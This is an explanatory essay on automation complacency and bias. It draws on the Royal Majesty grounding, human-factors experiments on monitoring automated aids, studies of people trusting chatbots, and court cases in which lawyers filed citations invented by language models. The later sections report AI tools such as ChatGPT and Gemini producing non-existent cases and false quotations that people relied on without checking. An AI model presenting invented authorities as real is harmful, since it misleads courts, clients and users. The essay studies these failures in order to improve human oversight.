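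The second officer never found the BB buoy, but he told the master he had seen it, first when the master telephoned to ask at about 21:45 and again when the master came to the bridge at about 22:00. The second officer later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that he thought the radar might have failed to pick up the buoy.

The master looked at the chart and the map and left the bridge at about 22:10. He later said he had not checked the position against the GPS or Loran-C himself because his officers had reported both buoys and the map showed the ship on its intended track. Both reasons depended on the failed GPS, though the officers' reports appeared to come from watching the sea. The second officer had relayed the GPS position as something he had seen himself.

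This did more harm than openly relaying the GPS position would have. If he had answered that the GPS put the ship past BB, the master would have known that this was the same information the map showed, and that nobody had found the buoy. West Midlands Police's chief constable was misled in a similar way when he understood that a football match mentioned by Copilot came from a Google search. In both cases, the person in charge might have asked for another check if he had known the real source.

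The master visited the bridge several times, spent some minutes looking at the ship's progress and corrected nothing. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that this may in turn have reassured his officers, who may have taken it as an inspection that the ship had passed. The master was relying on his officers, who were partly relying on him, and all of them were using the same GPS position.

### Evidence that nobody used

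The ship had plenty of evidence that did not depend on the GPS:

- **Loran-C.** It gave the correct position when the ship grounded, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, since by Degani's reckoning the ship was already 14 miles off course at 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.
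- **The depth sounder.** Its alarm was normally set to go off when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. On this voyage it was still at zero, the setting for harbours, which made it useless. The second officer could also have displayed the depth on his console by pressing a button. Either would have alerted him, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.
- **The radar.** The second officer had reduced its range from 12 miles to 6. At 12 miles it would have shown him Nantucket.
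- **The lookouts.** At about 20:30 one of them reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both reported high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, too far from the traffic lanes for ships there to see them normally. A few minutes before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer acknowledged these reports and did nothing about them.
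- **Two fishing boats.** Their crews saw the ship and agreed in Portuguese that it was in the wrong place. They also called it by radio in English, and one of them gave its position.

The NTSB thinks it was reasonable for the second officer not to answer the fishing boats. Their calls did not sound urgent and gave a position about 17 miles from where he thought he was, so he would have assumed they were meant for another ship. Because he trusted the GPS, he had a reason to dismiss a correct report of his own position.

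The master came to the bridge shortly after the lookouts reported the red lights, but nobody told him about them. The second officer did not pass on the lookouts' sightings to anyone, but he did report to the master a buoy he had not seen.

An automatic logger at the back of the bridge, which took the ship's course and speed from the GPS, printed a record of the failure. From 13:11 on the first day, it recorded a constant speed of 12.7 knots and a course that alternated between 197° and 000°, although the ship was steering about 336°.

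### The Board's findings

The NTSB gave a probable cause with four parts, and did not say how much each of them contributed:

- The watch officers relied too much on the automated features of the bridge system.
- Majesty Cruise Line, the owner, failed to ensure that its officers had adequate training in those features and in how automation affects the management of a bridge.
- The bridge system had deficiencies in its design, its implementation and the procedures for operating it.
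- The second officer failed to take corrective action after several signs that the ship was off course.

It named two contributing factors: inadequate international standards for training officers to use such systems, and inadequate international standards for designing, installing and testing them.

The second officer joined the ship on 1 May and stood watch alone after three weeks of on-the-job training, with no exam. STN Atlas offered courses on its equipment, but the company had not bought any and no rule required it to. In its letter to the company, *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the NTSB remarks that he had learned the system in routine conditions and so probably had very little experience of malfunctions.

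The Board made 28 new recommendations to nine organisations, and repeated two older ones to the Coast Guard about training bridge teams.

| Recipient | New recommendations | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Majesty Cruise Line | 4 | Train officers formally, use more than one source of position, review officers' performance, protect cables |
| US Coast Guard | 7 | Seek international standards for training, design and inspection; check bridge systems and watchkeeping on foreign passenger ships; continue research |
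| STN Atlas | 2 | Compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew to problems; recommend that customers analyse how each installation could fail |
| Raytheon Marine | 2 | Make dead-reckoning data identifiable; fit alarms that sound until someone silences them |
| National Marine Electronics Association | 3 | Revise the data standard so that it identifies dead reckoning; advise members on gaps in standards and on alarms |
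| International Electrotechnical Commission | 2 | Make a similar revision to its own standard; advise members on gaps |
| International Council of Cruise Lines | 6 | Urge members to improve training, watchkeeping, cabling, alarms and system design |
| International Chamber of Shipping and International Association of Independent Tanker Owners | 2, sent to both | Urge members to improve alarms and system design |

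The Board did not mention the master, who stood no regular watch, in its statement of probable cause. It considered that he had made a reasonable effort to follow the ship's progress and that the second officer had "grossly misled" him. But it found that his methods took no account of what the equipment could and could not do.

The Board's findings do not settle who has to pay or face punishment. US law bars its reports from use in civil suits for damages, as the NTSB's *Grounding of U.S. Passenger Vessel Empress of the North* (2008) notes. Majesty Cruise Line released the second officer after the accident.

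### Was it a single-point failure?

In its analysis of the equipment, the NTSB refers to "single-point catastrophic failures" such as the one on the *Royal Majesty*. Lützhöft and Dekker object that no single failure could have caused the accident, because accidents have several causes, each necessary and none sufficient alone. They also argue that the phrase obscures how this accident developed, as the gap slowly grew between the ship's real position and where the crew thought it was.

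The criticism of the phrase is a little unfair. The NTSB uses it in the engineer's sense, for a part whose failure can bring down a whole system because nothing backs it up, and it lists several factors in its probable cause. The phrase also fits an important feature of the accident, since one broken connection made all of the officers' apparent confirmations of their position misleading at once, including the plotted fixes, the map, the silent alarm and the buoys.

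The NTSB listed many things the second officer should have done. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that such a list does not explain why he acted as he did. They ask instead why each decision made sense to the crew at the time.

Their best answer concerns the antenna. Until February 1995 the ship's superstructure sometimes blocked the satellite signals. The GPS position then jumped about, the map jumped with it and the autopilot's alarm usually went off. The crew learned to recognise bad GPS data by these signs. The company moved the antenna, which largely cured the problem, but the cable now lay where somebody could trip over it. When the connection failed in June, dead reckoning produced a smooth series of positions, so the map stayed steady and the alarm stayed silent. In the crew's experience, that meant the GPS was working. (Researchers dispute whether complacency is a fair word for trust of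 this kind.)

Lützhöft and Dekker also distinguish information that was available from information the crew could realistically notice. An officer copying a latitude and longitude from the GPS will look at those numbers and may well miss two small codes between them. They make a similar argument about Loran-C, saying that it is hard to judge the distance between two positions without plotting them. This argument is less convincing, because the navigator expected GPS and Loran-C to agree to within about 500 metres near the US coast, and an officer could see that the longitudes no longer matched without working out the size of the gap.

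Jim Austin, a former naval navigator, criticises the NTSB from the opposite side, arguing in Professional Mariner that it concentrated on automation and almost ignored basic seamanship. He says any one of the traditional checks would have alerted the officers that something was wrong. He is probably right about that, but that doesn't explain why experienced officers neglected all of them.

Three watch officers and the master missed the same codes, and none of them properly compared the ship's position with Loran-C. When four people make the same mistake over 33 hours, their shared equipment, training and habits explain it better than individual carelessness does. Lützhöft and Dekker's account therefore explains more of the voyage than the NTSB's list of missed opportunities.

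They are less persuasive about the second officer's false report. They suggest that he thought of the buoy as a position, so saying he had seen it meant that the ship had passed that point. He may well have thought of it that way. But the master had asked whether he had seen the buoy, and the written procedures posted on the bridge required officers to notify the master if they failed to sight a navigation mark on time. He could have answered no without understanding the GPS or the autopilot. That answer, at 21:45, would have given the master a reason to check the ship's position 40 minutes before it ran aground.

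## Experiments on people who monitor automation

A single accident cannot show whether the officers of the *Royal Majesty* would have missed the same warning signs on a ship without GPS. Experimenters can compare people who have an automated aid with people who do the same work without one. They can also make the aid fail and count how many people notice.

Both automation complacency (monitoring a system too little) and automation bias (following its advice instead of looking at the evidence) can lead to omission or commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a failing engine because no alarm sounded. A commission error is following wrong advice from the machine, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alarm.

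### Missing what a steady machine misses

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions. The system missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the system's detection rate stayed constant at either about 88% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

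Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch for malfunctions that an automated system missed while they also steered and managed fuel. People caught 33% of these malfunctions when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept changing. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When the steering and fuel tasks were removed, people caught nearly all the malfunctions whether or not reliability varied, so they could clearly read the instruments.

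People did badly at monitoring both the system that detected a steady 88% of malfunctions and the one that detected a steady 56%. High reliability might explain poor monitoring of the first system, but the second missed almost half of all malfunctions. The unchanging detection rate seems to have dulled people's attention more than a high rate did.

In a rough calculation, the steady system, which detects 88% of malfunctions, misses about 12 out of 100, and a person who catches a third of those lets 8 through. The changing system detects 72% on average and misses 28, but a person who catches 82% of those lets 5 through. The system that detects fewer malfunctions on its own therefore leaves fewer undetected when a person monitors it. A designer who tests the machine and its human monitor separately and then combines the two results will overestimate how safe they are together.

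Real equipment often fails far less often than this. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman let the automation fail only once per session. Many participants who had other tasks to do missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

### When the aid is silent or wrong

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several experiments, Skitka describes a direct test of whether an aid makes people less watchful. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. For half of them, an aid announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. In 100 events, the aid was silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

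| How the aid handled the event | Events | Average handled correctly without the aid | Average handled correctly with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| No announcement | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it did not announce. Students who had never had an aid noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although an instrument on the same screen contradicted it. Only one student never did so. (The 97% is a little flattering, because any response to an unannounced event counted, even the wrong one. The scoring was the same for both groups.)

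The aid still improved the overall score by five events in 100. Students using it got about 11 more events right among those it handled correctly, and about 6 fewer right among the 12 it did not. If an error on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the others, the aid does more harm than good, and a company that counts only total errors would not notice.

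Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, found errors similar to the students' among professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. The automation falsely warned of an engine fire when no other signs of a fire were present. Every pilot who got the warning shut down the engine. Afterwards, 67% of them remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there.

Those memories are a problem for anyone who relies on a sign-off. As far as anyone can tell, the pilots believed what they reported, and a person who signs a statement that they checked a machine's work may also sincerely remember a check they never made.

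### Why people stop looking

Skitka's students did not check the aid enough, even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Too much trust in the machine, at least in their stated beliefs, therefore does not explain why they checked too little.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention explains much of both complacency and bias. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People attend to the tasks where neglect has visible results. If they neglect the steering, they see the aircraft drift at once, but if they neglect an automated gauge, they usually see nothing because the automation is handling it.

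This also helps to explain why, as Parasuraman and Manzey found, practice does not remove the effect and experts show it as well as novices. Someone who practises with a mostly reliable system gets better at the manual tasks, but on the automated one they mainly learn that checking turns up nothing and that they can skip it.

Skitka tested whether people fail to look at other evidence or look at it and then dismiss it. She asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft in trouble. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student chose 18 times which source to follow, knowing how reliable each was and how far away the nearest airport was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. In similar tests with a car and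 a nuclear power plant, participants also showed no general preference for the computer.

People who had both sources in front of them did not favour the machine, which suggests that the students in the flight simulation had mostly failed to look at the gauges. But the imaginary cases were much easier, because the students judging them did not have to steer an aircraft and were told what the gauges showed.

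People can also check the right information and still accept a wrong diagnosis. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) recorded which readings people called up before they accepted a machine's diagnosis. About a fifth of those who accepted a false diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so a log of their mouse clicks would have shown a complete review.

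How well people perform also depends on how much of the work the machine does. In the NASA talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. An aid that points out nearby aircraft leaves the decision to the pilot, while one that gives an order to climb makes most of the decision for them. People usually do better with the second kind while it works and worse when it fails, especially the first time. Wickens bases this on a combined analysis of earlier studies and on an experiment in which students moved a simulated robotic arm. The guidance was correct for six trials but led towards a table on the seventh, and students whose autopilot was following it coped worse than those who were steering along it themselves.

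Wickens also describes a way to reduce the drop in performance when automation fails. Forty-eight people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, it directed one aircraft into the path of another. Controllers normally see traffic from above, which makes heights hard to judge, but half of the participants also had a side view that showed the heights. The side view helped a little while the aid was right and a great deal when it first failed. The participants could see the data behind the advice and had the training to understand it.

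### Making people accountable

Organisations often respond to such errors by making somebody answerable for the result. In their simulator study, Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots that they were accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference.

Some pilots felt accountable regardless of what the experimenters had told them. Mosier and colleagues found that these pilots were more likely to check the automation against other evidence and less likely to make errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it does not show that feeling accountable caused the difference. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

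In Skitka's study, students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This evidence has the same weakness, since students who had stopped checking might have described the aid that way afterwards.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran a stronger test in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), randomly assigning students to be held accountable for different things. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Holding students accountable for how fast they responded or how well they steered did not reduce these errors. Accountability seems to direct people's attention to whatever they expect to be asked about.

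An office that measures its reviewers by how many files they approve in a day holds them accountable for speed, so it should not expect their signatures to make them more careful about errors. The pilots' result is harder to explain, because they were also held accountable for their performance and it changed nothing. Perhaps an instruction in an experiment adds little for professionals who are already responsible for passengers' lives.

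### A second person, a warning and training with failures

Skitka's report describes an experiment in which 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked as pilot and co-pilot, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone.

On average, the participants missed 31% of the unannounced events. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31%, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. Working in pairs did not improve results by nearly that much. The two students in a pair relied on the same aid, so they tended to relax at the same moments, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do. A second reviewer who has other work to do is in much the same position.

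The same experiment tested some simple remedies. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about the two types of error and how to avoid them made 2.6 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported when they published the crew study.

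That difference makes sense, because a person who gets a wrong instruction at least knows there is something to check. When the aid is silent, the person has to remember to keep checking for the whole session without any prompt.

Parasuraman and Manzey write in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is true if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a one-third drop in commission errors is still worthwhile. Letting people experience automation failures can also be more effective than telling them about failures.

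Bahner and colleagues trained 23 engineering students to run the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half the group, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults that occurred during training.

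In the test that followed, the aid worked perfectly for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced some. Experiencing this one failure helped the first group more than hearing about failures had. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22% of them missed it, compared with 18% of the second group.

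Training in which the aid missed faults did not make students more careful about its diagnoses. On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with hardly any difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead. This made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch more closely when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people learned to distrust only the function that had failed during training.

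With only 23 participants, the exact percentages are uncertain, but it is clear enough that trainers have to know each important way a system can fail before they can demonstrate it. Those ways are much harder to list for a general-purpose language model than for an aid with an alarm and a diagnosis, which has few.

### Is complacency an explanation?

Sidney Dekker, who co-wrote one of the studies of the *Royal Majesty*, objected to the concept of complacency. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel called it a folk model, an everyday label that passes for a scientific explanation. For example, an investigator might say that an operator missed a failure because he was complacent, when her only evidence of complacency is that he missed the failure. Her explanation can't be disproved, and it doesn't show why he missed it.

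This criticism is fair for many accident reports but weaker for the experiments. Parasuraman and his colleagues predicted that people would miss more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and the results could have gone the other way. They also found that the effect disappeared when people had nothing else to do. A label that fits every missed failure would not predict either result.

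Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a more precise objection in 2000. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even someone who monitors perfectly will miss some failures. If a gauge stays in the red for ten seconds, as in Skitka's simulation, and a person's other work makes it sensible to check it every 20 seconds, that person will miss half of the failures without doing anything wrong. Moray and Inagaki conclude that missing a failure doesn't show that a person was complacent unless they looked less often than they should have.

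Bahner and colleagues measured how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses. They listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and counted how many of them each student called up. The aid diagnosed nine faults correctly before it gave a false diagnosis. During those nine faults, students who later accepted the false diagnosis called up 49% of the necessary readings, while those who later rejected it called up 89%.

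Moray and Inagaki could still ask whether 100% is the right standard, since checking takes time and an aid that has been right nine times in a row may not need a full check on the tenth. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid might have made a sensible trade if they had watched the gauges less in order to steer better. But they steered no better than the students without the aid, so the attention they saved brought no measurable benefit.

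Outside the laboratory, the objection is stronger. Investigators of the *Royal Majesty* knew that the officers had missed two small codes on a display, but they had no record of where the officers had been looking or how often. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) add that words such as "over-reliance" can lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy. If operators seem to rely on a machine too much, the obvious response is to retrain them or change the procedures, which leaves other causes of the same behaviour in place. Another remedy on the *Royal Majesty* would have been to connect the external alarm, which did not depend on anyone's vigilance.

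### People who rely on language models

The older aids signaled events and identified faults. A language model can answer almost any question and explain its answer in fluent prose, so people may not treat it the same way.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult an AI chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, these participants scored about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their scores, but the scores still depended on whether the chatbot was right.

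These are commission errors much like those in the flight simulator. Most participants who answered incorrectly could have worked out the answer with a little effort, and some would have got it right without the chatbot. In this respect, people using language models follow the older pattern.

The experiments do not show whether complacency also occurs, because each person answered only a handful of problems and the chatbot was often wrong. Parasuraman's participants needed about 20 minutes with a steady system before they began to miss its failures. People now use the same model for months and may rarely catch it in an error. Those conditions are closer to the ones in which Molloy and Parasuraman's participants missed the only failure, so a short experiment with frequent errors probably underestimates the problem.

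All of these participants, unlike many users of AI, could understand the evidence they had to check. The students could read the gauges, the pilots knew the signs of an engine fire, and the reasoning problems needed no special training. Their results are therefore close to a best case. When accountability, warnings and practice with failures helped, they did so by getting people to look at evidence they already understood. These measures would do little for people who cannot understand the evidence.

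Steyvers and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed people a model's answers to questions, many of them hard for a layperson, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People had no gauge to check, and they overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although these did not come with more accurate answers or help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

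## Lawyers who file AI research they have not checked

English and American courts follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite those decisions in the arguments they file. A language model asked for supporting cases may invent some, with names, dates and page numbers. Lawyers keep filing these invented cases, although they can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists by looking it up in a database.

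In *Ayinde v Haringey*, an English judgment on the problem, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) recounts the 2023 American case *Mata v. Avianca*. A lawyer had cited cases from ChatGPT, and neither the court nor the opposing lawyer could find seven of them. When the judge ordered him to produce the seven cases, he asked ChatGPT to summarise them and filed what it wrote, so he relied on the same source he needed to check.

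### An outline that passed between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates jointly represented the plaintiff. In April 2025 they filed a ten-page brief on whether the insurer could withhold certain documents. Michael Wilner, a retired judge, was to decide the question as the court-appointed special master for such disputes.

The argument began with Trent Copeland, a senior lawyer at Ellis George who was busy preparing for a trial. He did research with AI tools, including Google's Gemini, and emailed K&L Gates an outline containing the results. He believed the outline was accurate but had not checked it, and he did not mention that he had used AI. He had read the State Bar's guidance on AI and knew he was supposed to check.

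The K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief had once worked at Ellis George, trusted its standards, and assumed that someone there had checked the citations in the outline. He verified the cases he had found himself but not the research in the outline, whose origin he didn't know. A K&L Gates partner commented on the draft and presumed that whoever finalised it would check the citations. Ellis George finalised and filed the brief, and Copeland assumed that somebody had checked the citations.

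About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Both sides had to file at the same time and could not reply to each other, so the insurer's lawyers had little reason to look up the cases, which left the checking to Wilner. He found the authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked several up to learn more. One did not exist, and another did not contain the passage quoted from it. He later wrote that he had come close to putting the invented material in a judicial order.

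Wilner emailed the lawyers about the two citations at around four in the afternoon. By about six they had filed a corrected brief, which replaced those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. The K&L Gates partner explained that he had thought the problem was probably limited to what Wilner had found. But Wilner had looked up only a small sample of the cases, so two bad citations were evidence of more.

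They disclosed the use of AI only after Wilner demanded sworn explanations. He threw out the briefs and refused the plaintiff's request for the documents, although he thought the plaintiff was clearly not at fault. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his own fees for dealing with the problem and $5,000 went towards the insurer's legal costs. He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, because he accepted their apologies and considered the episode a "collective debacle".

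### A solicitor who relied on his client

Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank in London for £89.4 million. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, put 45 citations before the court in witness statements and letters. Eighteen referred to cases that did not exist, and many of the others did not support the points they were cited for.

Al-Haroun had done the research with public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had complete confidence in it. Hussain used it without checking, although he knew that Al-Haroun was not a lawyer. The K&L Gates lawyers, by contrast, did not know that their colleague's outline came from AI. Hardwig defended laypeople who rely on experts, but in this case an expert relied on a layperson, which Sharp called extraordinary.

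A barrister also saw the documents and advised against making the application. According to Hussain's lawyer, the barrister did not point out that any citations were fake, though there was some dispute about exactly what he had advised. A reader can judge whether an application is likely to succeed without looking up every case, so his review was a poor substitute for a citation check.

One of the court's judicial assistants finally checked all 45 citations. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge reading the papers. Sharp took this as a sign that Hussain had not known the decision was fake, since an attempt to deceive Dias in this way was bound to fail. Contempt of court requires knowing that the material is false or lacking an honest belief that it is true, so he did not face contempt proceedings, but the court referred him to his regulator. Al-Haroun apologised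 and accepted responsibility, but the court was concerned with the lawyers' conduct.

### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who files a document in a US federal court certifies that existing law supports its arguments, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". English lawyers must not mislead the court and must put forward only arguments that are properly arguable. Solicitors also remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

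These rules apply no matter who wrote the text. A lawyer who signs without making a reasonable inquiry has broken Rule 11 whether the words came from a chatbot, a trainee or a client. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware case under a state rule with the same wording, Lori Will (2026) held that lawyers cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, much less to an AI program. Sharp similarly compared a lawyer who relies on AI to one who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search.

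This means courts don't have to determine whether a lawyer used AI, which they often cannot do. In *Ayinde*, a homelessness case against a London council, a trainee barrister named Sarah Forey cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to research or draft the document, and the first judge, Ritchie, could not determine whether she had. He still ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each, because she had included the cases without caring whether they were real. Sharp later thought Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. Sharp referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because Forey was so junior and there were questions about how others had trained and supervised her.

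The rule determines who must answer for a filing, but it does not ensure that they look at it. The law centre's solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, did not normally check barristers' citations. When the council's lawyers wrote that they could not find the five cases, Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the errors as "cosmetic". Amadigwe approved it after asking for one change, from "I" and "me" to "we". That change made the law centre jointly responsible for claims he had not evaluated. Sharp referred him to his regulator too, but cleared the paralegal, who had repeatedly asked Forey for copies of the cases.

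### How courts divide the blame

American courts have mostly agreed that everyone who signs a bad filing breaks the rule. They have disagreed about who should pay.

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed two briefs in a patent case had broken Rule 11. One of them had used AI to research and draft most of the text. The lead lawyer had never looked at the briefs. The local counsel, a Kansas lawyer working with the Texas lawyers who ran the case, received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full, noticed nothing odd about the citations and relied on the drafters for their accuracy. The court did not penalise one lawyer, who had written the first draft of some sections of one brief, and penalised the other four according to their roles. The sanctions totalled $12,000, according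 to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

In a ruling reported in November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors anyway.

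| Case | Who faced a penalty | Who escaped one |
|---|---|---|
| *Lacey*, California, May 2025 | Both law firms ($31,100) | All the individual lawyers |
| *IBSpot.com*, Pennsylvania, January 2026 | Senior lawyer ($4,000); local counsel (had to share his firm's AI policy) | |
| *Lexos*, Kansas, February 2026 | Four signers, including local counsel ($12,000 in total) | One signer with a small role |
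| Federal court, Delaware, November 2026 | Two lawyers (fines) | Local counsel |
| *Leiske*, Delaware state court, November 2026 | The lawyer who signed ($2,500) | His firm |

Local counsel who did not write a brief can check it fairly independently, but only if they receive it early enough. Leniency is understandable when they have only a few hours to check a long brief, but a court that excuses them for receiving it late gives the other lawyers no reason to send it sooner. The Kansas approach is harsher on the individual lawyer but more likely to get briefs properly checked.

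The firms were penalised in *Lacey*, but in *Leiske*, Will fined only the lawyer, Richard Rollo, as Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports. The rule in *Leiske* made the firm jointly responsible unless there were exceptional circumstances, and Will had ordered it to explain its training and policies. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, adds that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, was leading a trial of the tool he used, and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Penalising the firms made sense in *Lacey* because the failure lay in the handover between them, and no one person could have been sure of preventing it.

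Courts have been less willing to let senior lawyers shift the blame to junior staff. In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, Barago (2026) describes lawyers who said that a law clerk had filed an earlier version of their brief by mistake. The court called this a "blame game" and made the lawyers and their firms pay the other side's costs. In the *IBSpot.com* case, the senior lawyer had dismissed her firm's junior lawyer before she answered the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, but the court still held her and the local counsel responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) gives the amounts.

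Some judges have also considered whether a lawyer's supervisors share responsibility. ComplexDiscovery quotes an appeal judge, Glickman, who wrote that supervising lawyers may be accountable "if training and oversight have been neglected". Bloomberg Law's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026) reports that after a federal prosecutor in North Carolina filed fabricated quotations, a judge summoned the leaders of the prosecutor's office to explain why the whole office should not share responsibility.

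### Whether penalties have reduced the practice

Penalties did not rise steadily between 2025 and late 2026. The $31,100 in *Lacey* is still the largest payment among these cases. In May 2026 a judge in Maine imposed no fine but ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and set up checking procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

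Filing unchecked AI research can have worse consequences than a fine. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a lawyer who was fined only $250, but the judge also found him inadequate to represent the group on whose behalf he was suing, which delayed their settlement.

Some lawyers have repeated the mistake, even while facing a penalty for it. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer filed a brief with 13 fake citations and invented quotations from eight real cases. When the court ordered him to explain why it should not penalise him, his response contained more false citations. *U.S. District Court of Maryland Addresses Hallucinated Cases* (Langham, 2026) reports that another lawyer cited non-existent authorities in two separate matters.

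Penalties have not stopped lawyers from filing unchecked AI research, but they may have made it rarer than it would otherwise be. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about invented citations. Even rapid growth in the database would not show whether penalties deter lawyers, because lawyers are also using AI more and judges are looking harder for its errors. To measure the effect of penalties, researchers would need to know what share of AI-assisted filings contain false citations, including the ones nobody catches.

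Ignorance of the risk explains little, since Copeland had read the guidance and Rollo led his firm's work on AI. Sharp concluded that publishing guidance is not enough by itself and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, which seems right. Accountability for accuracy made students more careful in Skitka's experiments, but a lawyer who believes a colleague has already checked the citations sees no reason to check them again. A firm could address this by having one named person open every cited case before filing and record having done so.

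### Where inability begins

Checking a legal argument involves several questions, and they get harder:

1. Does the case exist? Anyone can look it up, and in England the National Archives provides a free database.
2. Does the quotation appear in it? This takes a text search.
3. Does the case support the point? The reader has to understand the decision.
4. Is there a more important case that the argument leaves out? The reader has to know the field or research it afresh.

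Most of the lawyers in these cases failed at the first two questions, which they could easily have answered. Similarly, West Midlands Police could have looked up the West Ham match. A firm that checks only those two questions will still miss the other kinds of error.

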